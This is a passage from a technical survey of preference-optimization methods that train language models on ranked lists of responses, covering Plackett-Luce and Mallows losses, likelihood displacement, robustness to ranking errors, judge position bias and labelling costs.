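Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynamicPO*, found that equal weights can hurt accuracy. They trained Llama-2-7B to pick a user's next item from 21 candidates. With 15 rejected items per example on Goodreads, a dataset of book ratings, DMPO picked the right book 53.5% of the time and Softmax-DPO 67.8%. As DMPO's training loss fell, the share of rejected items that the model rated at least as likely as the chosen one rose from 6.3% to 7.6%. Most rejected items were already easy to tell apart from the chosen one, and they dominated DMPO's average.

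On LastFM, a music dataset, DMPO's accuracy rose from 62.2% with one rejected item to 63.3% with three, then fell to 58.5% with 15. Softmax-DPO's rose from 63.9% with one to 67.5% with 19. With only about 120 test sequences, each score has a standard error of about four points, so the Goodreads result is stronger evidence. With 19 rejected items, explicitly selecting hard negatives raised DMPO's accuracy by nine points but Softmax-DPO's by only one, which suggests that the softmax weights already provide most of the benefit of selecting hard negatives.

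*HPS* (2025) makes the emphasis adjustable. It draws rejected responses from a distribution that favours harder ones, and a parameter γ controls how strongly.

The smoothed Mallows losses of Tang and Feng weight comparisons differently. The derivative of σ(s_l − s_w) has the size σ(s_l − s_w)(1 − σ(s_l − s_w)), which is largest when the scores are equal. Leaving out the prompt's dispersion weight, the push on each response of a pair is:

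| Lead of the preferred response | DPO | Smoothed Mallows |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

DPO gives the largest gradient weight to the pairs that the model misorders most badly, while the Mallows loss gives them almost none. The small weight limits the damage from a wrong label but slows correction when the label is right. Every pair starts with an implicit reward margin of zero, so a pair can only become badly misordered through training on other data.

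The Mallows top-k loss can also push down the score of the second-best response early in training. Suppose a judge ranks the top two of five responses and training has just begun. The comparison between first and second place counts four times, so the second response gets a net downward push of 0.25, the same as each unranked response. The Plackett-Luce top-2 loss pushes it up by 0.55. If the scores could move freely, the second response's score would start to rise under the Mallows loss only after the first response's score was about 1.1 points higher.

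### When the best response becomes less likely

The Plackett-Luce and all-pairs losses depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same if every score in a list falls by the same amount. This is why PRO needed its supervised term. Scoring responses relative to the reference policy does not remove the problem, because the implicit rewards can still all fall together. The best response can therefore lose probability during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

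Pairwise training commonly lowers the likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO greatly lowered both, on test data as well as training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on the problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) warns that the lost probability can go to unsafe responses.

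Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO* (a method later renamed C2-DPO), explain it by noting that the training target places only one constraint on two probabilities, the winner's and the loser's, so it cannot determine them. Suppose the reference policy gives the winner a probability of 0.02 and the loser 0.01, β is 1, and the target is for the winner to be preferred 10 times out of 11. The trained model then has to make the winner 20 times as likely as the loser. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, but so do 0.004 and 0.0002.

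A ranking of K responses sets K − 1 ratios between their probabilities but does not determine how large those probabilities are overall. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, a longer list would fix the overall level only if it covered most of what the model might write, and lists of four or nine responses cover far too little.

The missing constraint explains why displacement is possible, but whether it happens depends on how the responses' gradients overlap. Let vⱼ be the gradient of log π_θ(yⱼ | x), with the responses numbered in the judge's order. After a small step with learning rate η, the best response's log-probability changes by about

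$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \approx \eta\beta \Big( |g_1|\,\|v_1\|^2 - \sum_{j=2}^{K} g_j\, v_1 \cdot v_j \Big)$$

For a single pair, |g₁| equals g₂, so the winner loses probability only if v₁·v₂ is larger than ‖v₁‖². That requires the loser's gradient to be longer than the winner's, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same condition. Updates from other prompts can also lower the winner's probability. In an experiment with 64 prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a step on one pair alone raised the preferred response's probability, but with many pairs, the gradients from one pair affected related responses in others.

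*The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to words that the two responses share. It argues that as the rejected response becomes unlikely, the slope of the loss with respect to that response's probability grows without limit, while the slope for the chosen response vanishes. However, the slopes with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, so they cancel exactly on a shared opening. Words shared after the responses diverge have different contexts, and the outcome for those words depends on the network.

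The formula also suggests that the full-ranking loss should make displacement worse when the worst response is a near-copy of the best with one serious mistake, and milder when the best response mostly resembles its closest rivals. Suppose the best response's gradient v₁ overlaps only with the worst response's gradient v_K, and let c = v₁·v_K / ‖v₁‖². At the start of training, the all-pairs loss makes the best response more likely as long as c is below 1. Plackett-Luce pushes the worst response down harder, so c must be below 0.69 for four responses and 0.49 for nine. Overlap with the second-best response has the opposite effect, because both losses raise that response and Plackett-Luce raises it more relative to the best one.

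At the start of training, Softmax-DPO divides the downward push equally among the rejected responses. With four responses, an overlap with a single rejected one lowers the winner's likelihood only if c exceeds 3. This is consistent with an experiment by Chen and colleagues on LastFM, in which the preferred item's implicit reward rose more, and more steadily, under Softmax-DPO than under DPO. But the responses in that experiment were short titles and the rejected ones were random, so the result may not hold for long answers sampled from one model. Studies of displacement published in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used pairs, so the effect of full rankings is largely untested.

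Emphasising hard negatives could also backfire. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* describes earlier work that linked displacement to pairs of similar responses and found that removing those pairs worked better than adding a supervised term. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* found that a step on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar to the preferred one. Such responses will therefore tend to become the hard negatives, and the softmax concentrates its downward push on them.

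### Hard labels and ways to fix the level

Each stage of PL-DPO is a classification problem, and Asadi and colleagues point out that its labels are hard, meaning that they assign all the probability to the observed winner. No finite scores can match such a label, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen. With one ranking per prompt, only early stopping or the limits of the network stop the gaps from growing. A soft label sets a finite target. If it gives the winner of a pair 90%, the ideal gap is log 9, or about 2.2 points, and the gradient reverses when the gap is larger. Soft labels still determine only the ratio between the two probabilities, not their level.

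Asadi and colleagues fix the level by adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\lambda\,(\log q_w + \log q_l)^2$$

The penalty keeps the sum of the two implicit rewards near zero, so they cannot both fall far. It improved on plain DPO in tests on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A penalty on the sum of all K implicit rewards would similarly prevent the rewards in a list from all falling far, but the experiments used only pairs.

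Other remedies act directly on the preferred response's likelihood. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO-Positive, which penalizes a drop in that likelihood, and notes that Meta added a supervised term to DPO when training Llama. Both additions need only the best response's log-probability, so they work as easily with a ranking as with a pair.

A fall in the best response's probability isn't always harmful. Asadi and colleagues observed that raising it did not always produce the best model, and that the best results usually came from raising the probability of some responses outside the training data. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) suggests a reason. Preferred responses often lie near the peaks of the reference policy, and learning a broad mix of qualities, such as helpfulness and style, may spread probability from those peaks to other good answers.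 The loss looks the same in this case as in harmful displacement, so a developer has to examine what the trained model writes to tell them apart.

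## What errors in the ranking do to training

Training raises the score of the top-ranked response, even if it is ranked there by mistake. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error.

Judges often swap two responses of nearly equal quality. In a list of four, swapping two neighbours leaves five of the six pairwise comparisons correct, so Kendall's tau with the true order is 0.67. Ranking a poor response first is a more serious error. Moving the worst of four responses to the top reverses three comparisons and lowers tau to 0.

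Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, can cause both errors. Asking again with the responses in the same order will not average it out. When people disagree, each person's ranking may be right for that person, so disagreement isn't strictly an error. But when a prompt has only one ranking, a minority opinion can't be distinguished from a mistake.

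### A poor response in first place

Suppose responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a judge ranks them C, A, B. Plackett-Luce gives C a 9% chance of being picked first, so C's score gets an upward push of 0.91. If the ranking is split into pairs instead, C's score gets an upward push of 0.88 for beating A and another of 0.73 for beating B.

The table shows the push on each score, where positive means upward. The last column is C's upward push divided by the downward push C gets from the correct ranking A, B, C. This is the number of correct rankings needed to cancel the error at these scores, and it doesn't depend on whether a loss sums or averages its terms.

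| Loss | C | A | B | Correct rankings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | +0.91 | −0.40 | −0.51 | 2.5 |
| All pairs | +1.61 | −0.61 | −1.00 | 4.2 |
| Best against worst only | +0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | 6.1 |
| Best response only (Softmax-DPO) | +0.91 | −0.67 | −0.24 | 10.1 |
| Smoothed Mallows, whole ranking | +0.21 | −0.01 | −0.20 | 1.1 |

Plackett-Luce is less affected than all-pairs splitting when a response is wrongly ranked first, because it includes that response in only one choice. The best-only loss also does badly, because the response was already unlikely to win. A correct ranking therefore barely lowers its score, and one error outweighs ten correct rankings.

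Plackett-Luce has no such advantage when a good response is wrongly placed last. For the ranking B, C, A, it pushes A down by 1.55, and it takes 4.6 correct rankings to cancel that, compared with 4.2 for all pairs.

### A loss that allows for a wrong ranking

Wu and colleagues changed the Plackett-Luce loss to allow for errors in the recorded ranking. For each prompt and candidate list, they start with the distribution that puts all its probability on the recorded ranking τ, then consider every distribution over the K! possible rankings within total-variation distance ρ of it. Total-variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here equals the probability moved from τ to other rankings. This uncertainty set therefore contains every distribution that leaves at least 1 − ρ on τ.

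The robust loss is the highest expected Plackett-Luce loss in this set. The expected loss is highest when the whole of ρ goes to the single worst ranking, so it splits exactly into two parts:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{rob}} = (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\tau) + \rho\, \max_{\tau'} \ell_{\mathrm{PL}}(\tau')$$

The ranking with the highest Plackett-Luce loss puts the scores in ascending order, so it can be found by sorting, without checking all K! orders. The loss is minus the sum of the scores, which is the same for every order, plus the sum of the logs of the denominators. Take two neighbours with scores a and b, where a is higher and stands first, and let R be the sum of the exponentials of all the scores below them. Swapping the two changes only one denominator, from e^b + R to e^a + R, which is larger. Every such swap therefore raises the loss, and swaps remain possible until the scores are in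 ascending order.

The ordinary loss is 0.72 for the recorded ranking (A, B, C) and 3.72 for the worst-case ranking (C, B, A). With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 0.72 + 0.05 × 3.72 = 0.87.

The extra term does not reduce the push on a false winner. If the recorded ranking is C, A, B, the worst-case ranking C, B, A also begins with C, so C still gets an upward push of 0.91. The term mainly keeps scores from moving too far apart when they already match the recorded ranking. With two responses and ρ = 0.05, the gap stops growing at log 19, or 2.94 points. If the model scores two responses in the reverse of their recorded order, the recorded order is the worst case, and the loss is plain DPO. The method therefore limits the model's confidence in every ranking and relies on correct rankings outnumbering wrong ones.

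Wu and colleagues also proved convergence for scores that are linear in the model's parameters. With fixed lists, the robust loss is convex, and halving the distance to its minimum takes about four times as many samples. When the current model generates the lists, changing the model also changes its training data, and the loss is no longer convex. In that case, they prove convergence only to a nearly stationary point, and their bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the list length.

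### Results with corrupted rankings

To test the loss, Wu and colleagues deliberately corrupted rankings from UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. One type of corruption swapped the two neighbours with the closest annotation scores. The other moved a lower-ranked response to first place. They then measured Kendall's tau between each trained model's ranking and the uncorrupted ranking on held-out prompts. The results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, were:

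| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong response first in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong response first in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

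Swapping near-tied responses did limited damage. Plackett-Luce kept 89% of its original tau even when every training ranking had its closest neighbours swapped, but 28% when every ranking had a wrong response at the top.

The robust loss helped most in that last case, but only with ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.10, it did worse than plain Plackett-Luce in every row. The gains of 0.005 to 0.008 in the middle rows are too small to count for much, because Wu and colleagues report tau values that differ by 0.023 for the same setting. For Qwen3-0.6B with uncorrupted rankings and ρ = 0.10, tau is 0.284 in one table and 0.261 in another. A high ρ is clearly harmful, since tau on the same small model with 40% near-tie swaps fell from 0.274 at ρ = 0.05 to 0.103 at ρ = 0.50.

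Part of the gap between 0.039 and 0.103 may come from the number of comparisons rather than the likelihood, because the DPO baseline used only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt. When a wrong response moves to first place, the other three stay in their correct order. The later stages of Plackett-Luce use that order, as would all-pairs splitting, but a single pair with the promoted response as the chosen one does not include it. The gap also varied between models. With wrong winners in 40% of rankings, DPO's tau dropped from 0.333 to 0.138 on Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 0.316 to 0.302 on Qwen3-8B.

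Two existing robust versions of DPO did even worse on Qwen3-8B when every top rank was wrong, with taus of −0.056 and −0.016. These methods guard against an unrepresentative sample of prompts or pairs by giving more weight to examples with a high loss. When the labels are wrong, this can give more weight to the errors.

Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the current model generated the candidates and a seven-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones. Moving from two candidates to four did not reliably help until they added the robust term:

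| Candidates and ρ | Qwen3-0.6B win rate | Qwen3-8B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2, no robust term | 7.8% | 25.0% |
| 4, no robust term | 5.9% | 23.8% |
| 2, best ρ | 10.2% | 27.7% |
| 4, best ρ | 10.5% | 28.9% |

The best ρ was 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the robust term makes longer lists more reliable. But the term also helped with two candidates, and once it was in place, going from two candidates to four added only 0.3 and 1.2 points. If ties are counted as successes, two candidates did slightly better than four on Qwen3-8B, at 48.8% against 48.0%.

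### Small errors in near-certain preferences

A ranking can also cause trouble when it is almost right. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied how a small change in one preference probability affects the others that a model predicts. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply along a chain:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} \times \frac{P(C \succ B)}{P(B \succ C)}$$

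In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, and the data contain no comparisons between A and B. Suppose one training run learns 98.01% for A over C and another learns 99.99%, each within about 1% of the true 99%. The first model then predicts that A beats B 50% of the time. They give 96% for the second model's prediction, but their formula yields 99.5%.

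When a probability is close to 100%, a small change in it corresponds to a large change in score. Raising the probability that A beats C from 98.01% to 99.99% widens the gap between their scores from 3.9 to 9.2 points. B is about 3.9 points above C, so A goes from level with B to more than five points ahead.

Xu and Kankanhalli compared models by the size of the region of inputs where a change in one probability causes a change more than M times as large in another. They proved that this region is always smaller for Plackett-Luce with three or more responses than for Bradley-Terry. For M = 2, their formulas give 7.4% of the input square for Bradley-Terry and at most 4.2% for Plackett-Luce. The Plackett-Luce region shrinks further as lists grow.

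Katkuri and colleagues cite this theorem as proof that Plackett-Luce is strictly more robust, but it compares the probability of a whole ranking under Plackett-Luce with the probability of a single pair under Bradley-Terry. With the same scores, the two models give every pair the same probability, so Plackett-Luce's prediction for A against B also jumps from 50% to 99.5%. Even the probability of the full ranking A, B, C doubles in this example, from 0.49 to 0.98. A ranked list does help by comparing A and B directly, so the model doesn't have to infer their order through C, but splitting the list into all its pairs keeps that comparison too.

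Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences between dogs, cats and birds. One animal beat a second in 99% of examples, and the data included no comparisons between the first and third. They varied how often the second beat the third. Fairly small changes in that rate moved the trained model from almost never preferring the first animal to the third to almost always preferring it, though the shift didn't always happen where the theory predicted. The experiment used only pairs, so it doesn't show whether training on rankings would have been less sensitive to such changes.

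### Judges that favour a position

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judge models favoured the first response they read. The direction now depends on the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined pairs of summaries where a judge's verdict changed when their order was swapped. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later summary in both orders in 794 of 908 such cases, and the earlier one in a single case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such cases, and chose the later summary in 68 and the earlier one in 38.

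The order in which responses are shown can strongly affect a judge's verdict. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that, when judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A judge choosing at random would reverse 50%. Judges that answer repeated questions consistently can still have this bias. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of any judge in the study (0.992) but was among the most position-biased.

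The most accurate way of asking GPT-4o to rank responses was also the most biased by their order in the prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, asked it to rank six responses to each prompt in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. When it wrote the ranking directly, it agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs. When it compared every pair first, those comparisons agreed with people on 80.8%. But the correlation between a response's place in the prompt and the verdict was also higher for direct rankings, at 0.056 against 0.033 for the comparisons. On lists of seven from Nectar, the dataset behind Starling, the correlations were 0.118 and 0.086. GPT-4o tended to favour earlier responses in all cases, but these correlations are weak, so position explains only a small part of the rankings.

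The effect of a judge's position bias on the fitted scores depends on how the developer orders the list. Suppose A is one point better than B, and the judge adds one point to whichever response comes first. If the order is random, A wins 69% of the time and the fitted gap is 0.80, modestly below the true gap. If A always comes second, the fitted gap is zero, and if it always comes first, the gap is two points. With a fixed order, such as always listing one model's responses first, the scores therefore include the position bias as if it were a difference in quality.

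Random order removes this confusion but leaves extra noise in each ranking. For pairs, the developer can also ask the judge to compare the responses in both orders. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy depends on how the two answers are combined. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, taking a final verdict from each order gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench, while averaging the judge's probabilities before choosing a winner gave 73.1%. Even when the two verdicts conflict, the judge often assigns a higher probability to one of them.

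Lists have too many possible orders to try them all. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) describes methods from search that rank several shuffled copies of a list, then choose the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to those rankings. Each extra shuffle requires another run of the judge.

### What the remedies cost

Label smoothing uses soft labels, which give the recorded winner a probability of, say, 95%. For pairs, this reduces the push on every winner by 0.05, so the false verdict that C beats A would push C up by 0.83 instead of 0.88. It also caps the gap between scores, even between a safe answer and a dangerous one. Xu and Kankanhalli call this a basic trade-off, since weakening strong preferences makes the other predictions steadier. They suggest keeping strong preferences in models that only suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow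 domain, and weakening them in general-purpose models. With longer lists, the developer must also decide which other rankings receive the remaining 5%. The robust loss gives it all to the ranking to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

Dropping close calls removes the errors that did the least harm in Wu and colleagues' experiments. It may also reduce position bias, which Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, found to depend strongly on the difference in quality between responses. But the filter relies on the same judge that made the ranking. If a reward model badly overrates a response, the response appears to win clearly and the example stays in. A judge model's uncertainty also poorly predicts where people disagree. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the spread of GPT-4o's judgements had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.27 with the spread of human judgements on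 MT-Bench.

Stopping at the top k discards the lower ranks, where careless annotators may be least reliable. *STAIF* keeps only the first choice, which makes a response wrongly ranked first more damaging. Suppose judges follow Plackett-Luce with scores of 2, 1 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and an error moves the last-ranked response to the top in one ranking out of five. With unlimited data, the fitted score gap between A and C falls from 2 to 1.31 for the full likelihood, 1.21 for all pairs and 0.94 for the best response only.

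Order-only models such as the smoothed Mallows loss did best in the earlier table of pushes, but they push just as weakly when the label is right and the language model is wrong.

None of these methods can distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake. If a third of people prefer B to A, a developer can smooth or discard their rankings, but the resulting scores will not show how many people held that view. The developer can preserve the split by collecting rankings of the same list from several people and fitting all of them. With three people, a two-to-one majority for A puts its score 0.69 points above B's, and labelling costs three times as much as for a single ranking.

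## What ranked lists cost and how long they should be

Training on a ranked list requires a model to generate K responses, a judge to read and order them, and a training run to process them. The work of generating, reading and processing the responses grows roughly in proportion to K. The work of ordering them grows with K² only if the judge compares every pair.

Generating K responses to one prompt takes less than K times the compute of generating one, because the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result for every response. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason to work with lists. A developer who samples and ranks five responses but trains only on the best and the worst saves only training time, because the other three have already been generated and ranked.

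### Human time

A list also saves time because the annotator reads the prompt only once. Suppose that the prompt and each response take a minute to read. An annotator then reads a list of nine in 10 minutes. Under Plackett-Luce with equally good responses, ranking that list gives as much information as 12.3 separate comparisons, which would take 37 minutes at three minutes each. A list of four takes 5 minutes to read, and the equivalent comparisons take 11.5 minutes.

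This leaves out the time spent deciding. People can produce an order without comparing every pair, since a sorting procedure can skip pairs whose order follows from earlier answers. *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022) tested this on medical images. Sorting 50 images took about 210 comparisons instead of 1,225. Each comparison took 2.6 times as long, probably because the procedure skips many of the easy ones, but the total time still fell from 25 minutes to under 11. Agreement between raters rose slightly, from 0.71 to 0.77. However, an image takes only a second or two to judge, while an annotator who sorts long responses has to remember or reread them.

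A common rule of thumb is to compare at most about seven items at once. It is usually traced to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. His evidence came from items such as digits and tones. Annotators can reread responses, which loosens the limit, but responses are much harder to remember than digits. Seven is a reasonable default, though there is little direct evidence for it in this task. OpenAI had annotators rank up to nine responses at once for InstructGPT.

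Annotators can also give less than a full ranking. In best-worst scaling, they see four items and mark only the best and the worst. *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) used this method to collect judgements about sentence pairs. The two marks determine five of the six pairwise orders. If judges follow Plackett-Luce and the items are equally good, the marks carry as much information as 3.58 pairwise comparisons, against 3.83 for the full ranking.

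Splitting wastes much of this information. Only the best item is a separator in Khetan and Oh's sense, so only its three comparisons are safe to extract, and together they carry at most as much information as 1.5 independent comparisons. The exact likelihood is easy to compute here because it sums the probabilities of only two rankings, one for each order of the middle items.

### Ratings or rankings

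With ratings, annotators score each response without comparing it to others, but this isn't always faster. In a study of computer-generated gestures, *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people finished each page about six seconds sooner when they chose between two clips than when they rated them, and they agreed with each other more (0.77 against 0.62). For summaries, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that ranking gave more reliable results per hour than rating for coherence, but not for repetition. Most of the summaries avoided repetition, so annotators had to rank summaries that were nearly tied.

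The two formats can also give different answers, as Bansal, Dang and Grover found in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). They collected ratings from one to seven for responses by Alpaca-7B, and separately asked which of two responses was better. People and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did both tasks. The ratings and the direct choices disagreed in more than half of the comparisons:

| Ratings against direct choices | People | GPT-3.5 |
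|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement involves a tie, so it is less serious than the headline figure suggests. A seven-point scale produces many ties, and Bansal and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses. But when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of that is ordinary disagreement between people, since different annotators did the two tasks, but such disagreement can't explain the result for GPT-3.5.

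The feedback format also affected the trained system. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those from an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained model's selections won 45% of the time and the ratings-trained model's won 39%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings-trained model's selections did slightly better. A developer who collects rankings and then tests with a pairwise judge will therefore tend to see rankings do well.

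Later studies mostly find comparisons more consistent than ratings but disagree on whether they are quicker. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants agreed more on comparisons but weren't significantly faster, partly because they spent much of the roughly ten seconds per rating reading the captions. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal work, raises the problem of answer length. Good legal answers may be longer because they deal with edge cases, but people can also prefer length for its own sake, and a ranking doesn't show which of these explains their choice.

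### Calls to a judge model

A developer using a judge model can score each response alone, ask for the whole order in one call, or compare pairs. Merge sort, a standard sorting procedure, needs fewer pairwise calls than comparing every pair. The table gives the number of calls and the amount of text the judge reads, assuming the prompt and grading instructions total 400 tokens and each response is 400 tokens long.

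| Method | Calls, K = 4 | Calls, K = 8 | Tokens read, K = 4 | Tokens read, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one call | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 3,600 |
| Score each response | 4 | 8 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Merge sort (at most) | 5 | 17 | 6,000 | 20,400 |
| Every pair | 6 | 28 | 7,200 | 33,600 |

Asking in both orders to reduce position bias doubles the figures in the last two rows. For four responses, merge sort saves at most a call or two over comparing all pairs, and it takes longer if the developer can run calls in parallel, because later comparisons depend on earlier ones. Merge sort also treats every verdict as correct, so a single wrong one can put a response several places too high. Comparing all pairs gives each response K − 1 verdicts, which can offset one another.

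In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for comparisons of 46,500 pairs, each in both orders. At those prices, rating five responses to one prompt costs about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs costs about 13 cents. Liu and colleagues, who labelled every pair, note that the number of labels grows with the square of the list's length. They could pay for the labels once, before training, but a developer whose model generates new lists throughout training has to pay for every new list.

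Scoring responses takes little effort, but the scores are coarse and can leave responses tied. Even a reward model with continuous outputs produced an exact tie in 11.5% of the five-response lists built for *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, because it computed its scores in a low-precision number format.

Ranking the whole list in a single judge call is the cheapest option. The earlier results for GPT-4o suggest that it need not be less accurate, though the order of the responses in the prompt affected these rankings more. The saving does not depend on the choice of likelihood. Katkuri and colleagues needed one judge call per list whether they fitted the rankings with Plackett-Luce or as pairs.

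### Training time and memory

Training compute depends on how many times the language model processes each response. One forward pass per response is enough, as with InstructGPT's reward model, however many pairs the developer forms. One backward pass per response is also enough, because the derivatives from all the pairs add up to a single weight for each response. Compute therefore grows with the number of responses, K, for both Plackett-Luce and all-pairs splitting. DPO-style losses also need the reference policy's log-probabilities, which the developer can compute once and store.

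Memory grows with K too, because the backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass for every response in the list. If a long list doesn't fit, the developer can first compute all the scores without keeping those results, work out the weight on each response's gradient, and then run each response forward again and backward, one at a time. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so this adds about a third to the compute and cuts the memory to what a single response needs.

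Training on pairs takes longer when software stores each pair as a separate record, because the model then processes the same response again for every pair it appears in. When Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one pair per prompt took 1.5 hours, lists of three took 2.3 hours, and lists of five took 3.5 hours, so the time was close to proportional to the number of responses. Training on top-two rankings split into separate pairs took 11.5 hours. A top-two ranking of five responses contains seven pairs, so the model processes 14 responses instead of five, which accounts for most of the difference. If they had grouped the pairs as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, training should have taken close to 3.5 hours.

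### Tests of list length and ranking depth

Tang and Feng varied both the number of responses in a list and how many of them the loss treats as ranked. Their main test was AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's. They also used Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical prompts. All rows use the smoothed Mallows loss.

| Responses in list | Ranked | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard win rate |
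|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (best and worst of five) | 1 | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 50.5% | 40.3% | 36.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 49.7% | 39.6% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 52.6% | 41.1% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 4 | 51.1% | 39.9% | 37.4% |

With lists of five responses, ranking only the top two worked best, but its lead over ranking three means little because the plain win rates have standard errors of about 1.7 points. The length-controlled win rates have much smaller standard errors and show a clearer advantage for ranking two. These standard errors reflect the choice of test questions, not how much the result would change if Tang and Feng trained the model again. On Arena-Hard, ranking three or four was slightly better.

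Tang and Feng suggest that the lower places are harder to rank and so add noise. The form of the loss could also explain the result. With two responses ranked, the loss compares the second with each of the three below it. With four ranked, it compares only neighbours, so the best responses are never compared directly with the worst. Under Plackett-Luce, ranking one more response adds a stage without changing the earlier ones, so the Mallows result may not hold there.

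In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Qwen2.5-1.5B got consistently better at ordering the test responses correctly and picking out the best one as the number of candidates grew. This held for both PL-DPO and the paper's own total-variation loss.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The second experiment added candidates and kept them all ranked, which is closer to Tang and Feng's comparison of lists of two, three and five responses. Longer lists also tended to help in that comparison, on AlpacaEval. The second experiment's rankings were also much cleaner. Tang and Feng drew all five responses from the model they were training, so many were probably close in quality. The second experiment's dataset mixed responses from models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the smallest model came last in 80% of the lists. The filter then removed every list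 with a near-tie, leaving 2,279 of 3,854 lists.

The measures differ too. Training on full rankings is close to training a model to order five given responses, so the lower ranks help directly with that task. Learning that the fourth-ranked response is better than the fifth may not improve a win rate, which depends on the one response the model writes.

Filtering out lists with near-ties discards a larger share of them as lists get longer. In that dataset, 59% of the lists of five had no near-tie in any of the four gaps between neighbouring responses. If each gap passed independently at the same rate, 35% of lists of nine would remain. The true figure would probably be lower, because nine responses spread over the same range of quality are closer together.

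Neither experiment held the budget fixed. Tang and Feng report that their top-two method roughly matched DPO with about 40% of the prompts. But it trains on five responses per prompt and DPO trains on two, so both process about the same number of responses. Tang and Feng had also ranked five responses per prompt for DPO, so their method saved prompts and labels but not training compute.

A developer with a fixed number of responses has to choose between longer lists and more prompts. By the equal-quality formula, 36 responses are worth 18 comparisons as pairs, 34 as nine lists of four and 49 as four lists of nine. The lists of nine give the highest count but cover only four prompts, and the count assumes that the judge forms an independent impression of every response. For most purposes, lists of four or five get much of the gain while leaving room for more varied prompts. Liu and colleagues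 also found diminishing returns in 2024 with a 770-million-parameter model. Most losses did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ improved reliably up to eight.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

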